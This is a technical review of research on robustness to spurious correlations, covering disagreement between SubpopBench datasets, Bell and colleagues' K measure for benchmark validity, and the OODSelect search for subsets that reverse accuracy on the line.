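Robustness methods can rank differently on two datasets even under the same metric. Bell and colleagues compared the worst-group accuracies that SubpopBench reports for different datasets. On Waterbirds, DFR has the highest score, 91.0%. On NICO++, which contains images of objects, plants and animals in settings such as grass, rock and dim light, DFR has the second-lowest, 23.7%. Across all the methods, scores on the two datasets are negatively correlated.

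When benchmarks disagree, researchers often average each method's scores over all of them. Bell and colleagues object that this average may mix scores that measure different things. They propose tests for discarding unsuitable benchmarks and a way to find the benchmark most like a developer's own data.

### How much the two datasets disagree

The scores come from the SubpopBench setting with group labels in both training and validation data. The table shows scores, in percent, for eight of the 19 methods. CRT refits the last layer on balanced samples, while ReWeightCRT refits it on reweighted samples.

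| Method | Waterbirds, worst-group | NICO++, worst-group | NICO++, pooled |
|---|---|---|---|
| DFR | 91.0 | 23.7 | 75.6 |
| LISA | 88.7 | 42.7 | 84.7 |
| Group reweighting | 86.9 | 41.9 | 85.7 |
| CRT | 79.7 | 43.3 | 85.2 |
| Group DRO | 78.6 | 37.8 | 83.2 |
| ReWeightCRT | 78.4 | 23.3 | 85.0 |
| JTT | 72.0 | 40.0 | 85.1 |
| ERM | 69.1 | 37.6 | 84.5 |

Across all 19 methods, the correlation between the two worst-group columns is −0.15, too close to zero to establish a negative relationship with so few methods. Removing DFR changes it to +0.18. In the setting without any group labels, DFR ranks first on both datasets, with 89.0% on Waterbirds and 38.0% on NICO++, and the correlation is +0.39. Removing DFR there also reverses the sign, to −0.12.

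Bell and colleagues also describe Waterbirds and CelebA as only mildly correlated. The correlation between the published scores is 0.38, but it rises to 0.70 without MMD. This method penalizes differences in features between groups, and its worst-group accuracy on CelebA is only 24.4%.

The NICO++ scores depend on very small test groups, so noise could hide a real relationship between the two benchmarks. Four methods score exactly 40.0% with no variation between seeds, as they would with two correct answers out of five. If the worst group has five images, one more correct answer in one of three runs can raise a method's mean by 6.7 points. Sixteen of the 19 methods score within 6.7 points of each other.

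DFR's low worst-group accuracy on NICO++ is harder to dismiss as noise because its pooled accuracy, over 17,483 images, is also 9 points below ERM's. ReWeightCRT has an even lower worst-group accuracy, but its pooled accuracy is slightly above ERM's, so its last place may be due to a few images.

Yang and colleagues also ran ERM, JTT and DFR from 11 sets of initial network weights. With group labels, DFR had higher worst-group accuracy than ERM on Waterbirds in all 11 comparisons. On NICO++, DFR was higher in one comparison, tied in two and lower in eight. DFR's ranking relative to ERM therefore seems to differ between the two benchmarks, even if the negative correlation across methods isn't real.

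A probable cause is that DFR refits its last layer on group-balanced data, and the NICO++ validation set, a natural source of such data, has on average only about 24 images for each of the 360 possible groups. SubpopBench also classifies Waterbirds as having a spurious correlation, but NICO++ as having rare classes, rare attributes and class-attribute combinations missing from training. There is no particular reason to expect a method that corrects a spurious correlation to do well on NICO++.

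### Three requirements for a benchmark

Bell and colleagues propose that a benchmark for spurious correlations should meet three requirements. ERM should do worse on some groups than on others, because otherwise there is no failure to correct. Different methods should get different scores. Benchmarks that measure similar things should rank methods similarly, which is called convergent validity.

They measure the ERM requirement by the standard deviation of ERM's accuracies across groups, and the difference between methods by the standard deviation of their worst-group accuracies. *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* sets a condition related to the ERM requirement. It argues that ERM often comes first on popular out-of-distribution benchmarks because their test data contain no harmful shift in a spurious correlation, so these benchmarks don't measure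 the robustness they are supposed to.

Convergent validity requires a measure of how similar two benchmarks are. Bell and colleagues use the difficulty that the spurious correlation adds to the task, which they call $K$:

$$K = \log \frac{P(Y \mid X, M_{RW})}{P(Y \mid X, M_{ERM})} .$$

Here $X$ and $Y$ are the inputs and correct labels of the worst test group. $M_{ERM}$ is an ordinary model, and $M_{RW}$ is the same network trained with each example weighted inversely to the size of its group. $K$ is positive if the reweighted model gives the correct labels a higher probability. The published values are small enough to suggest that $K$ is averaged over examples. If so, and if the logarithms are natural, Waterbirds' $K$ of 1.32 means that reweighting typically makes the correct label 3.7 times as probable, and CelebA's $K$ of 2.39 means about 11 times.

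### Why mutual information is not enough

Researchers often measure a spurious correlation by the mutual information between the label $Y$ and the attribute $A$:

$$I(Y;A) = H(Y) + H(A) - H(Y,A) .$$

Here $H$ is entropy, a measure of how uncertain a variable's value is. Mutual information depends only on how often each label and attribute occur together. How much a model relies on a shortcut also depends on how easily it can recognize the attribute and how hard the real task is. If noise replaced every background in Waterbirds, mutual information would stay the same, but the backgrounds would no longer help a model guess the label.

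Bell and colleagues built two datasets with the same group sizes as Waterbirds. Citybirds contains birds pasted onto urban and rural scenes. Animals vs. Plants (AvP) contains photographs from Asia and Europe, with region as the attribute. Because the group sizes match, mutual information is the same for all three datasets, about 0.37 in natural-log units. But $K$ is 1.32 for Waterbirds and Citybirds and only 0.22 for AvP. A simple classifier could identify the region no better than chance, so a model had little opportunity to use it.

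$K$ also changed as expected when Bell and colleagues modified Waterbirds. It rose as they strengthened the link between bird and background or added noise to the birds, and fell as they added noise to the backgrounds. Recalculating $K$ with other learning rates and batch sizes gave values that correlated above 0.9 with the originals.

### Which benchmarks pass

To test convergent validity for Waterbirds, Bell and colleagues correlate its method scores with those from each of the other benchmarks. They then fit a line to these correlations against the difference in $K$. Agreement should fall as the difference grows, so they use the negative of the slope as the validity score, and higher is better. The spreads in the table are standard deviations in percentage points.

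| Benchmark | $K$ | Spread of ERM's group accuracies | Spread of methods' worst-group accuracies | Convergent validity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | 2.39 | 23.6 | 13.9 | 0.34 |
| CheXpert | 1.35 | 31.5 | 22.9 | 0.33 |
| Waterbirds | 1.32 | 12.7 | 5.3 | 0.41 |
| Citybirds | 1.32 | 15.6 | 11.0 | 0.41 |
| CivilComments | 1.00 | 19.4 | 8.1 | 0.30 |
| Colored MNIST | 0.80 | 35.7 | 22.5 | 0.24 |
| AvP | 0.22 | 6.5 | 3.0 | −0.01 |
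| MetaShift | 0.18 | 9.8 | 3.0 | 0.15 |
| ImageNetBG | −0.01 | 0.7 | 2.2 | 0.03 |
| MultiNLI | −0.15 | 10.8 | 10.9 | −0.04 |

ImageNetBG, which uses ImageNet pictures to study reliance on backgrounds, fails all three tests. MultiNLI and AvP fail only convergent validity. NICO++ has the lowest $K$, −0.47, but its ERM group accuracies have a spread of 11.1 points, and Bell and colleagues count it as valid. A low $K$ indicates only that something other than the spurious correlation makes the task hard, so it doesn't disqualify a dataset.

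No numerical threshold determines whether a benchmark passes. A spread of 2.95 points between methods counts as enough for MetaShift, but 2.16 points is too little for ImageNetBG. Each convergent-validity slope is also estimated from only a few benchmarks, including Citybirds, a near copy of Waterbirds. These two have the same $K$, and their agreement improves both of their scores.

The case against MultiNLI is particularly weak. Bell and colleagues calculate $K$ with a ResNet-50 for images and BERT for text, and they say that values from the two networks are not comparable. MultiNLI and CivilComments are the only text benchmarks, and a single pair can't determine a slope. The two benchmarks' convergent-validity scores must therefore depend on comparisons with image benchmarks, which Bell and colleagues rule out.

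### When K is near zero

$K$ compares ERM with reweighting, so it is close to zero whenever reweighting changes nothing. ImageNetBG has no background labels in SubpopBench, and methods treat its nine classes as the groups. Yang and colleagues list identical results for ERM and reweighting on all ten measures, which is expected if the classes are already equal in size. A $K$ of −0.01 therefore does not measure how much a network relies on the backgrounds.

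ImageNetBG's spread of 0.7 points is also hard to reconcile with the SubpopBench scores. ERM correctly classified 88.4% of all images and 81.0% of those in its worst class. With nine equally large classes, those two figures imply a standard deviation across classes of at least 2.6 points in a single run.

Developers could get the same misleading result by choosing the wrong attribute. In the chest X-ray experiment by Alloula and colleagues, groups based on diagnosis and sex were already equal in size, so $K$ calculated with them would be about zero despite the strong pacemaker shortcut. Alloula and colleagues suggest that developers who don't know what causes a bias may do better to avoid mitigation methods. Bell and colleagues acknowledge that $K$ needs group labels, and in their tests it got worse at detecting a spurious correlation as they corrupted more of the labels.

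A negative $K$ can also mean that reweighting failed to remove a shortcut. Sagawa and colleagues found that reweighting didn't help on MultiNLI, but group DRO with early stopping did. But when Bell and colleagues recalculated $K$ with group DRO instead of reweighting, the two versions had a correlation of 0.97. The choice between those methods evidently matters little under their training settings, though another stopping rule might change the result for MultiNLI.

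### Choosing a method from other benchmarks

Bell and colleagues then tested whether these measures help a developer choose a method. They compared three rules:

- Use the method with the best average over all benchmarks, which was group DRO.
- Use the method with the best average over valid benchmarks, which was group resampling.
- Calculate $K$ for the new dataset and use the best method on the valid benchmark with the closest $K$.

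They applied the rules to eight benchmarks and to Dollar Street, a collection of household photographs from around the world that has 42 classes and uses geographic regions as groups. The table gives worst-group test accuracy in percent. CBLoss adjusts example weights for unequal group sizes, and focal loss puts more weight on examples that the model classifies poorly.

| New dataset | Group DRO | Resampling | Closest benchmark's best method | Method and benchmark |
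|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | 87.22 | 85.37 | 87.41 | CBLoss, CheXpert |
| CheXpert | 71.82 | 74.21 | 73.95 | Reweighting, Citybirds |
| Citybirds | 89.46 | 88.16 | 88.52 | LISA, Waterbirds |
| CivilComments | 72.53 | 72.50 | – | – |
| Colored MNIST | 70.83 | 70.99 | 71.09 | LISA, Waterbirds |
| MetaShift | 75.90 | 80.00 | 72.31 | LISA, Colored MNIST |
| NICO++ | 33.33 | 35.56 | 35.56 | Resampling, MetaShift |
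| Waterbirds | 84.79 | 85.57 | 86.68 | Reweighting, Citybirds |
| Dollar Street | 58.65 | 58.81 | 59.25 | Focal loss, NICO++ |

CivilComments has no entry under the third rule because the only other text benchmark is MultiNLI, which Bell and colleagues had rejected.

Resampling beats group DRO on six of the nine datasets, but the average gain is only 0.7 points, and it falls to 0.3 without MetaShift. On Colored MNIST and Dollar Street, the gain is 0.16 points. Two of the three losses, on CelebA and Citybirds, are larger than three of the six gains. If the two methods were equally likely to win on each dataset, resampling would win on at least six of the nine about a quarter of the time.

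Choosing a method by the benchmark with the closest $K$ beats resampling on five of eight datasets, ties on NICO++ and loses on two. The gains range from 0.10 to 2.04 points, but the loss on MetaShift is 7.69 points. Averaged over the eight datasets, resampling scores 72.3%, this rule 71.8% and group DRO 71.5%. By this average, a developer would do better to always use resampling than to choose by $K$.

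The loss on MetaShift followed from a close decision. MetaShift's $K$ differs by 0.62 from Colored MNIST's and by 0.65 from NICO++'s, so a slightly different estimate would have pointed to focal loss instead of LISA.

Dollar Street is the most realistic trial because it was not used to rank the methods. The best result there is only 0.60 points above group DRO. The choice of focal loss for that result also depends on a fragile result from NICO++, where focal loss averages 37.78% and resampling 35.56%. These means fit three runs of 40.0, 40.0 and 33.3% for focal loss and 40.0, 33.3 and 33.3% for resampling. Focal loss may have won because the worst group's score in one run was two out of five instead of one out of three.

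The gain on Waterbirds is a little larger, at 1.1 points over resampling, but it came from Citybirds, which uses the same birds. Developers rarely have a labelled benchmark that close to their own data.

The trial gives some support for simple methods. Bell and colleagues found that CRT, group reweighting, group resampling and group DRO combined a high median worst-group accuracy with little variation between benchmarks. For many of the more stable methods, $K$ accounted for a large part of the remaining variation. This helps describe when scores rise and fall, but it doesn't establish which of these methods is best at a given $K$.

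### The same benchmark run twice

Bell and colleagues based their opening comparison on published SubpopBench scores but reran the methods for the later tests. They selected models on validation data, whereas Yang and colleagues had selected them on test data in this setting. The table compares worst-group accuracy in the two sets of runs.

| Dataset | Method | Yang and colleagues | Bell and colleagues |
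|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Group DRO | 78.6 | 84.8 |
| Waterbirds | Resampling | 77.7 | 85.6 |
| Waterbirds | Reweighting | 86.9 | 86.7 |
| Waterbirds | LISA | 88.7 | 87.0 |
| MetaShift | Group DRO | 85.6 | 75.9 |
| MetaShift | Resampling | 85.6 | 80.0 |
| MetaShift | LISA | 84.1 | 72.3 |

In the new runs, LISA has the highest score on Waterbirds, so DFR, the method behind the original reversal, must have lost at least 4 points. Resampling now leads group DRO by 4.1 points on MetaShift, its largest lead in the trial, but the two tied there in the earlier runs. Their order also changes on Waterbirds and CivilComments. Selecting on test data can explain why some of the older scores are higher, but not why group DRO and resampling improved on Waterbirds. These changes are larger than most of the gains in the trial, for which Bell and colleagues report no spread between runs.

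Two benchmarks can disagree because they measure different things or because either ranking is unstable. One way to check for instability is to run the same benchmark twice and compare the rankings. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026), a study of convergent validity across 56 AI benchmarks, makes this check by comparing its model rankings with those from HELM, a public set of language-model evaluations. The average rank correlation was 0.74 on ten benchmarks but only 0.25 on four others, where answers had to match a label exactly. The correlation on those four was probably low because HELM included worked examples in its prompts and the new study didn't. The study excluded them before comparing the remaining benchmarks.

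The WILDS results add little evidence. Bell and colleagues report similar disagreement there, but their published comparison covers only four methods, including ERM. With four methods, a correlation must exceed 0.95 to be statistically significant at the 5% level, so low or negative values are unsurprising.

### Learning which method suits a dataset

*OOD-Chameleon* (Jiang and Teney, 2024) addresses the shortage of benchmarks by creating many training sets from a few sources. It resamples collections such as CelebA and CivilComments to vary dataset size, class and attribute balance, and the strength of the spurious correlation. It trains models on these datasets with ERM, group DRO, oversampling, undersampling and logit adjustment, then trains a separate network to predict which of the five methods will suit a new dataset.

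This selector doesn't require training a model on the new data first, whereas $K$ requires training two. Its inputs include the dataset's size, the degree of each imbalance and how easily a model can use the spurious feature. The last is one of the factors that mutual information doesn't capture. Jiang and Teney report lower average worst-group error with the selector than with any single method used throughout, including on datasets not used to train the selector.

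They count a method as suitable if its worst-group error is within 5 percentage points of the lowest, so that tiny leads aren't treated as meaningful. In the trial by Bell and colleagues, only one difference between the three rules' scores on the same dataset exceeds 5 points, the 7.69-point loss on MetaShift.

The selector depends on the shifts in new datasets resembling those in its training data. Most of the experiments also assume the training data have labels for the possible spurious attribute, though Jiang and Teney test estimated labels too. A developer who hasn't identified the shortcut would still have trouble describing the dataset correctly, whether to this selector or through $K$.

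## Pooled out-of-distribution tests that hide contrary subsets

Researchers can test robustness without group labels by training models on data from some sources, such as a few hospitals or cameras, and measuring pooled accuracy on data from another. On many of these tests, models with higher in-distribution accuracy also have higher out-of-distribution accuracy, a pattern called accuracy on the line. Many researchers have read this pattern as a sign that harmful spurious correlations are rare in practice. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, argue that pooling can produce it. They searched popular test sets for subsets on which models with higher in-distribution accuracy do worse, and some of the subsets they found contain about half of the test set or more.

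### Accuracy on the line

*Accuracy on the Line* tested more than 3,000 models and plotted each one with in-distribution accuracy on one axis and out-of-distribution accuracy on the other. Both axes use the probit scale $\Phi^{-1}(a)$, where $\Phi$ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function. This scale stretches the ranges near 0% and 100%, so a rise from 50% to 84% covers the same distance as a rise from 84% to 97.7%.

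On this scale, the points often lie close to a straight line. The line explains 99.6% of the variance for 219 ImageNet models tested on ImageNet-V2, a newer collection of similar photographs, and 98.4% for 162 FMoW models. The fit is looser on iWildCam, at 88.1% for models pretrained on ImageNet and 53.6% for models trained from scratch. Changing the hyperparameters, the training time or the amount of training data moved models along the line but rarely off it.

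The models lose accuracy on out-of-distribution data but mostly keep their order. If they relied on a harmful spurious correlation to different degrees, the line plotting out-of-distribution accuracy against in-distribution accuracy should slope downwards, because that reliance would raise in-distribution accuracy and lower out-of-distribution accuracy. A strong upward slope also makes in-distribution accuracy the main influence on every out-of-distribution score. *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?* (2025), a study of language models, therefore removes the part of each score that in-distribution performance predicts before comparing two out-of-distribution tests.

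*Accuracy on the Line* also reported exceptions. On Camelyon17, the WILDS dataset of tissue images, models with 95% in-distribution accuracy scored anywhere from about 50% to 95% on images from a new hospital. In *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, Teney, Lin and colleagues (2023) retrained the last layer of ten pretrained networks on the same dataset, for one to ten passes through the data. Within most of the networks, out-of-distribution accuracy fell as in-distribution accuracy rose. When they plotted all ten networks together after the same number of passes, the trend disappeared. They also found inverse patterns on four of five other datasets, including Waterbirds with worst-group accuracy as the out-of-distribution score. They argue that earlier studies compared too narrow a range of models.

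*Deconstructing Distributions* (2022) introduced CIFAR-10-NEG, a set of small object photographs on which classifiers with higher in-distribution accuracy do worse. Salaudeen and colleagues developed a general procedure for finding such sets.

### Searching for a contrary subset

Their procedure, OODSelect, doesn't use group labels. It needs only a record of which model classified which example correctly.

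1. Train hundreds or thousands of models on the same data and measure each one's accuracy on held-out in-distribution examples.
2. Run every model on the out-of-distribution test set, and record a 1 for each correct answer and a 0 for each wrong one.
3. Fix the number of examples to select, $S$.
4. Give each example a weight between 0 and 1, and adjust the weights by gradient descent to make the correlation between the two accuracies as low as possible.
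5. Measure the correlation on the selected examples with models that played no part in the selection.

Step 4 minimizes

$$\operatorname{corr}\big(a_{\text{ID}},\, a_{\text{OOD}}(s)\big) + \lambda\Big(S - \sum_j s_j\Big)^2 ,$$

where $s_j$ is the weight of example $j$, and $a_{\text{ID}}$ and $a_{\text{OOD}}(s)$ list all the models' accuracies on the probit scale. The second term keeps the total weight close to $S$. Salaudeen and colleagues used a random 60% of the models for the selection, 20% to choose its settings and the last 20% for the reported results. They treat a correlation below −0.3 as an inverse line and anything between −0.3 and 0.3 as weak.

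A pooled score can hide a reversal. In an invented example, three models are tested on 1,000 out-of-distribution images, 300 of which are in the contrary subset.

| Model | In-distribution | Pooled, all 1,000 | Contrary 300 | Other 700 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 95 | 76.4 | 40 | 92 |
| B | 90 | 72.4 | 50 | 82 |
| C | 85 | 68.4 | 60 | 72 |

The pooled scores rank the models in the same order as the in-distribution scores, but the scores on the 300 contrary images rank them in the reverse order. If contrary images made up more than half of the test set, the pooled ranking would reverse too.

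The size of a selected subset is easy to misread, because the subset is itself a pool. Let $c_j$ be the covariance, across models, between in-distribution accuracy and being right on example $j$. It is negative if better models tend to get that example wrong. On the plain accuracy scale, a subset $T$ has the covariance

$$\frac{1}{|T|}\sum_{j \in T} c_j .$$

The correlation has the same sign as this average, so a subset with a negative correlation can contain many examples on which better models do better. In the invented test set, adding 200 ordinary images to the 300 contrary ones gives accuracies of 60.8% for A, 62.8% for B and 64.8% for C. The order is still reversed on these 500 images, which are half of the test set, although only 30% of the test set is contrary. The probit scale changes the numbers, but a subset with a negative correlation can still contain many ordinary examples.

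### Results on seven test sets

Salaudeen and colleagues trained between 710 and 4,200 models for each dataset. They trained chest X-ray models on four collections to distinguish images with an abnormal finding from those without, and tested them on images from MIMIC-CXR. For Terra Incognita, a wildlife dataset, they trained on pictures from three camera locations and tested on a fourth. For PACS, they trained object classifiers on photographs, paintings and cartoons and tested them on sketches. For VLCS, they tested object classifiers on photographs from a collection not used in training.

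The table shows the largest subset that the paper counts as having an inverse line, with the correlations from its appendix. Rank correlation uses only the order of the models.

| Test set | Models | Examples | Largest subset | Correlation, full set → subset | Rank correlation, full set → subset |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays | 1,800 | 71,433 | 55,000 (77%) | 0.85 → −0.46 | 0.84 → −0.32 |
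| CivilComments | 710 | 52,823 | 25,000 (47%) | 0.98 → −0.96 | 0.90 → −0.73 |
| Camelyon17, hospital 5 | 944 | 146,722 | 60,000 (41%) | 0.80 → −0.62 | 0.48 → 0.28 |
| VLCS | 4,200 | 2,656 | 800 (30%) | 0.95 → −0.33 | 0.61 → −0.43 |
| Camelyon17, hospital 4 | 944 | 129,838 | 35,000 (27%) | 0.99 → −0.54 | 0.81 → −0.28 |
| Terra Incognita | 2,980 | 6,122 | 1,500 (25%) | 0.89 → −0.40 | 0.60 → −0.54 |
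| PACS | 2,804 | 3,929 | 250 (6%) | 0.81 → −0.30 | 0.67 → 0.35 |

For the chest X-rays, the main text gives a larger change, from 0.86 to −0.60 on the same number of images. The difference doesn't affect the conclusion, because smaller subsets have much stronger negative correlations. The appendix lists −0.97 for 40,000 X-rays, more than half of the test set. The correlation weakens to −0.83 at 50,000 and −0.02 at 60,000, as one would expect if the search was running out of contrary images and adding ordinary ones.

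On Terra Incognita, the correlation falls from 0.89 on the full test set to −0.77 on 1,000 selected images. The rank correlation on those images is only −0.22, with a listed uncertainty of 0.18. A few models with extreme accuracies can change an ordinary correlation much more than a rank correlation.

Salaudeen and colleagues conclude that their findings hold under rank correlation. This is true for the chest X-rays and CivilComments, but the rank correlation stays positive on PACS and hospital 5 of Camelyon17. Rank correlation is the more relevant measure for choosing between models, so these two datasets give little evidence of a reversed ranking. The evidence from PACS is weak even under ordinary correlation, which only just reaches the −0.3 threshold.

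The search also misses some subsets. For hospital 4, the correlation is −0.91 with 1,000 images and −0.99 with 5,000, but 0.07 with 2,500. Some 2,500 of those 5,000 images would almost certainly have a strong negative correlation, so gradient descent must have settled on a poor solution. The listed subset sizes are therefore not upper limits.

A negative correlation shows the direction of a trend, but not how much accuracy the better models lose. If accuracy on a subset fell steadily from 81% for the weakest model to 80% for the strongest, the correlation could be close to −1. A negative correlation also doesn't show that the best model on average becomes the worst on the subset. *Why it's critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine-learning metrics* (Jarvis, 2026) quotes Marzyeh Ghassemi, one of the paper's authors, as saying that the best average model "could be the worst model for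 6-75 percent of the new data". Those percentages match the subset sizes the paper gives for PACS and the chest X-rays. At those sizes the correlations are only weak to moderate, so the best model could easily rank in the middle.

The paper compares ordinary models that differ in architecture, pretraining and hyperparameters. It doesn't include robustness methods such as group DRO or JTT, so whether these subsets would also reverse the order of those methods is still an open question.

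### What the subsets contain

The selected Terra Incognita pictures include bobcats that are partly hidden or photographed in infrared. The pictures left out look more like the training data, with bobcats in daylight near the centre of the frame. A model that relied on daylight colours would do well on the left-out pictures and badly on the selected ones.

For the chest X-rays, Salaudeen and colleagues could compare patient records. The share of images without a finding is almost the same in the subset (39%) as in the full test set (38%). This helps rule out a simple threshold effect, in which better models are just more likely to report an abnormality. Such models would do worse on healthy patients, so the subset should contain a much larger share of healthy patients than the full test set.

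The label "Pleural Other", which covers less common conditions of the lung lining, applies to 68% of the subset and 61% of the full set. If the 68% refers to the 55,000-image subset, the share among the remaining images is about 38%. The subset also differs in sex, race and the presence of support devices such as tubes.

The paper states that models with better overall performance did worse on patients with pleural conditions or an enlarged cardiomediastinum, the central part of the chest. The higher share of such patients in the subset supports this only indirectly. A more direct test would measure the models' accuracy on all patients with one of these conditions and correlate it with in-distribution accuracy.

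Most of the datasets have no such records. Salaudeen and colleagues tried using language and vision-language models to describe how the selected images differ from the training images. For Terra Incognita, the suggested differences were frost, motion blur and glare. For VLCS, a set of everyday photographs, one suggestion was "x-ray or radiographic". Salaudeen and colleagues call these descriptions inconsistent.

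It also reports that subsets of different sizes share more images than chance would predict, even though a separate search found each one. This overlap shows that the search is fairly stable, but it is weaker evidence that the images share a recognizable feature, because every search used the same record of right and wrong answers.

### Whether the search creates the pattern

A search through tens of thousands of examples will probably find a subset that shows a negative correlation among the models used in the search, even if the pattern is accidental. Salaudeen and colleagues respond with several comparisons, some stronger than others.

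Random subsets keep a positive correlation, for example 0.84 for 55,000 X-rays and 0.79 for 250 sketches. This rules out small sample size as the cause of the contrary correlations. The search for subsets could still produce them, since random subsets involve no search.

The examples that the most models misclassify usually have a weak correlation, which suggests that the search isn't just picking difficult images. This comparison is almost uninformative for the smallest subsets, because accuracies barely vary if nearly every model fails on every image. Larger subsets are more informative. The 40,000 hardest X-rays have a correlation of 0.64, compared with −0.97 for those the search selected. For 25,000 comments from CivilComments, the correlation is 0.98 for the hardest and −0.96 for the selected ones.

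On other datasets, the two kinds of subset are harder to tell apart. The correlation is −0.23 for the 800 hardest VLCS images and −0.33 for the 800 selected ones. For subsets of 5,000 images from hospital 5, the correlations are −0.44 and −0.43, respectively. The paper's appendix contradicts one of its captions, which describes the correlation for the most misclassified examples as always near zero.

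The best reply is that the correlations were measured on models the search never used. If the selection had only exploited accidental errors of particular models, the pattern should disappear with new ones. For the chest X-rays, the pattern also held when the search models and the new models came from different architecture families, such as ResNets and vision transformers, though its strength changed. This and the large gap between the selected and hardest images make it very unlikely that the chest X-ray result is an accident.

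*The Illusion of Robustness* (2026), which studies how irrelevant context changes language models' answers, takes a similar precaution. It splits repeated trials of each question into separate sets so that chance errors in one estimate don't carry over into another.

OODSelect tests unseen models on the same images it used for selection, so it doesn't check whether the pattern holds for new images. The subset is a list of files, with no rule for identifying other images that belong in it. To test the daylight explanation, for instance, researchers could collect new infrared images and see whether better models again do worse.

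Even a real inverse pattern need not come from a spurious correlation. In a two-class task, a model that diagnoses 90% of patients correctly will match a wrong label 10% of the time, and a model that diagnoses 80% correctly will match it 20% of the time. Better models therefore score lower on mislabelled images, and a search for contrary examples would tend to select those images. The mislabelled birds in Waterbirds show that labelling errors can affect whole categories.

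Salaudeen and colleagues also tested vision-language models not trained on the specific tasks. These models' accuracy on the selected subsets had a positive correlation with their in-distribution accuracy, ranging from 0.62 on VLCS to 0.94 on the chest X-rays and 1.00 on Camelyon17. If most labels in the subsets were wrong, the more accurate of these models should have done worse on them too. The results therefore count against mislabeling as the explanation, provided the models do better than guessing, which is least certain for the medical images. The researchers rightly warn against calling these models robust, because the benchmarks' training data may be as unfamiliar to them as the test data, or they may have seen both.

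Different labelling rules could explain all of these results. The paper notes that the X-ray collections follow different annotation guidelines. A model that learned the training hospitals' rules closely could lose accuracy where MIMIC-CXR's rules differ, while a general-purpose model would have learned neither set of rules. Developers would still want to know about such a failure, but removing a visual shortcut would not fix it.

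The two versions of the paper's abstract differ on how common the problem is. In the preprint, the positive correlation "is often" an artefact of pooling, while in the conference version by Salaudeen and colleagues it "can be" one. The second wording fits the evidence better. "Artefact" may also be too strong, because the pooled correlation correctly describes the pooled data. A hospital whose patients resemble the whole test set would still do best on average with the model with the highest pooled accuracy, though it would have good reason to check which patients that model fails.

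### Benchmarks without a harmful shift

*Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, which shares its lead author with the OODSelect paper, makes the related argument that popular benchmarks contain no harmful shift in a spurious correlation. The paper derives conditions for such a shift and shows that accuracy on the line disappears when they hold. Most of the leading datasets it examined still show accuracy on the line, so it considers them misspecified for testing robustness to such shifts.

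An earlier workshop paper, *On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning* (2024), gives one such condition. The misleading correlation must either reverse or become a much weaker signal in the test data. Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025) uses pictures of cows on grass and camels on sand to explain the problem.

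A hypothetical example shows why a small weakening isn't enough. Suppose one model uses only the animal's shape and is right 85% of the time on any background. Another also uses the background, and is right on 97% of animals in their usual setting and 60% of those in other settings.

| Animals in their usual setting | Shape only | Shape and background |
|---|---|---|
| 90% (training data) | 85.0 | 93.3 |
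| 70% | 85.0 | 85.9 |
| 50% | 85.0 | 78.5 |

When 70% of the animals in a test set are in their usual setting, the background is less reliable than in training, but the model that uses it still ranks first. It loses first place only when that share drops below about 68%. A new hospital or camera may also shift the data too little to change the ranking.

The same problem can arise with chest drains, the shortcut in the earlier X-ray example. Stanford HAI points out that doctors insert the drain only after diagnosing a collapsed lung, so a model that relies on the drain can miss untreated patients. If most patients with a collapsed lung at the new hospital have drains, the shortcut will raise pooled accuracy there too.

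The misspecification paper recommends looking for natural interventions, such as a pandemic, that break old correlations. According to Stanford HAI, the paper also advises against averaging results over datasets (Bell and colleagues give the same advice) and against selecting models by a score that ignores how people will use them.

The claim that popular benchmarks lack harmful shifts is compatible with the signs of such shifts found inside them if the shifts affect only some of the examples and the rest outweigh those examples in the pooled score. Salaudeen and colleagues therefore suggest using the selected subsets as separate tests.

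However, a missing line doesn't prove that a test is well specified, because wrong labels or different labelling rules can remove the line just as a harmful shift in a spurious correlation does. OODSelect chooses examples because they break the line, so the break isn't evidence that they measure reliance on a shortcut. That requires separate evidence, such as the infrared pictures or the patient records.

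Ranking methods only on a selected subset would also repeat the problem with tests made only of bias-conflicting images. On VLCS, models with relatively low in-distribution accuracy did better on the selected images than on the full test set, so a method could move up the ranking by getting worse at the ordinary task. Salaudeen and colleagues call for methods that improve accuracy on both the subset and the full set, which requires reporting both scores.
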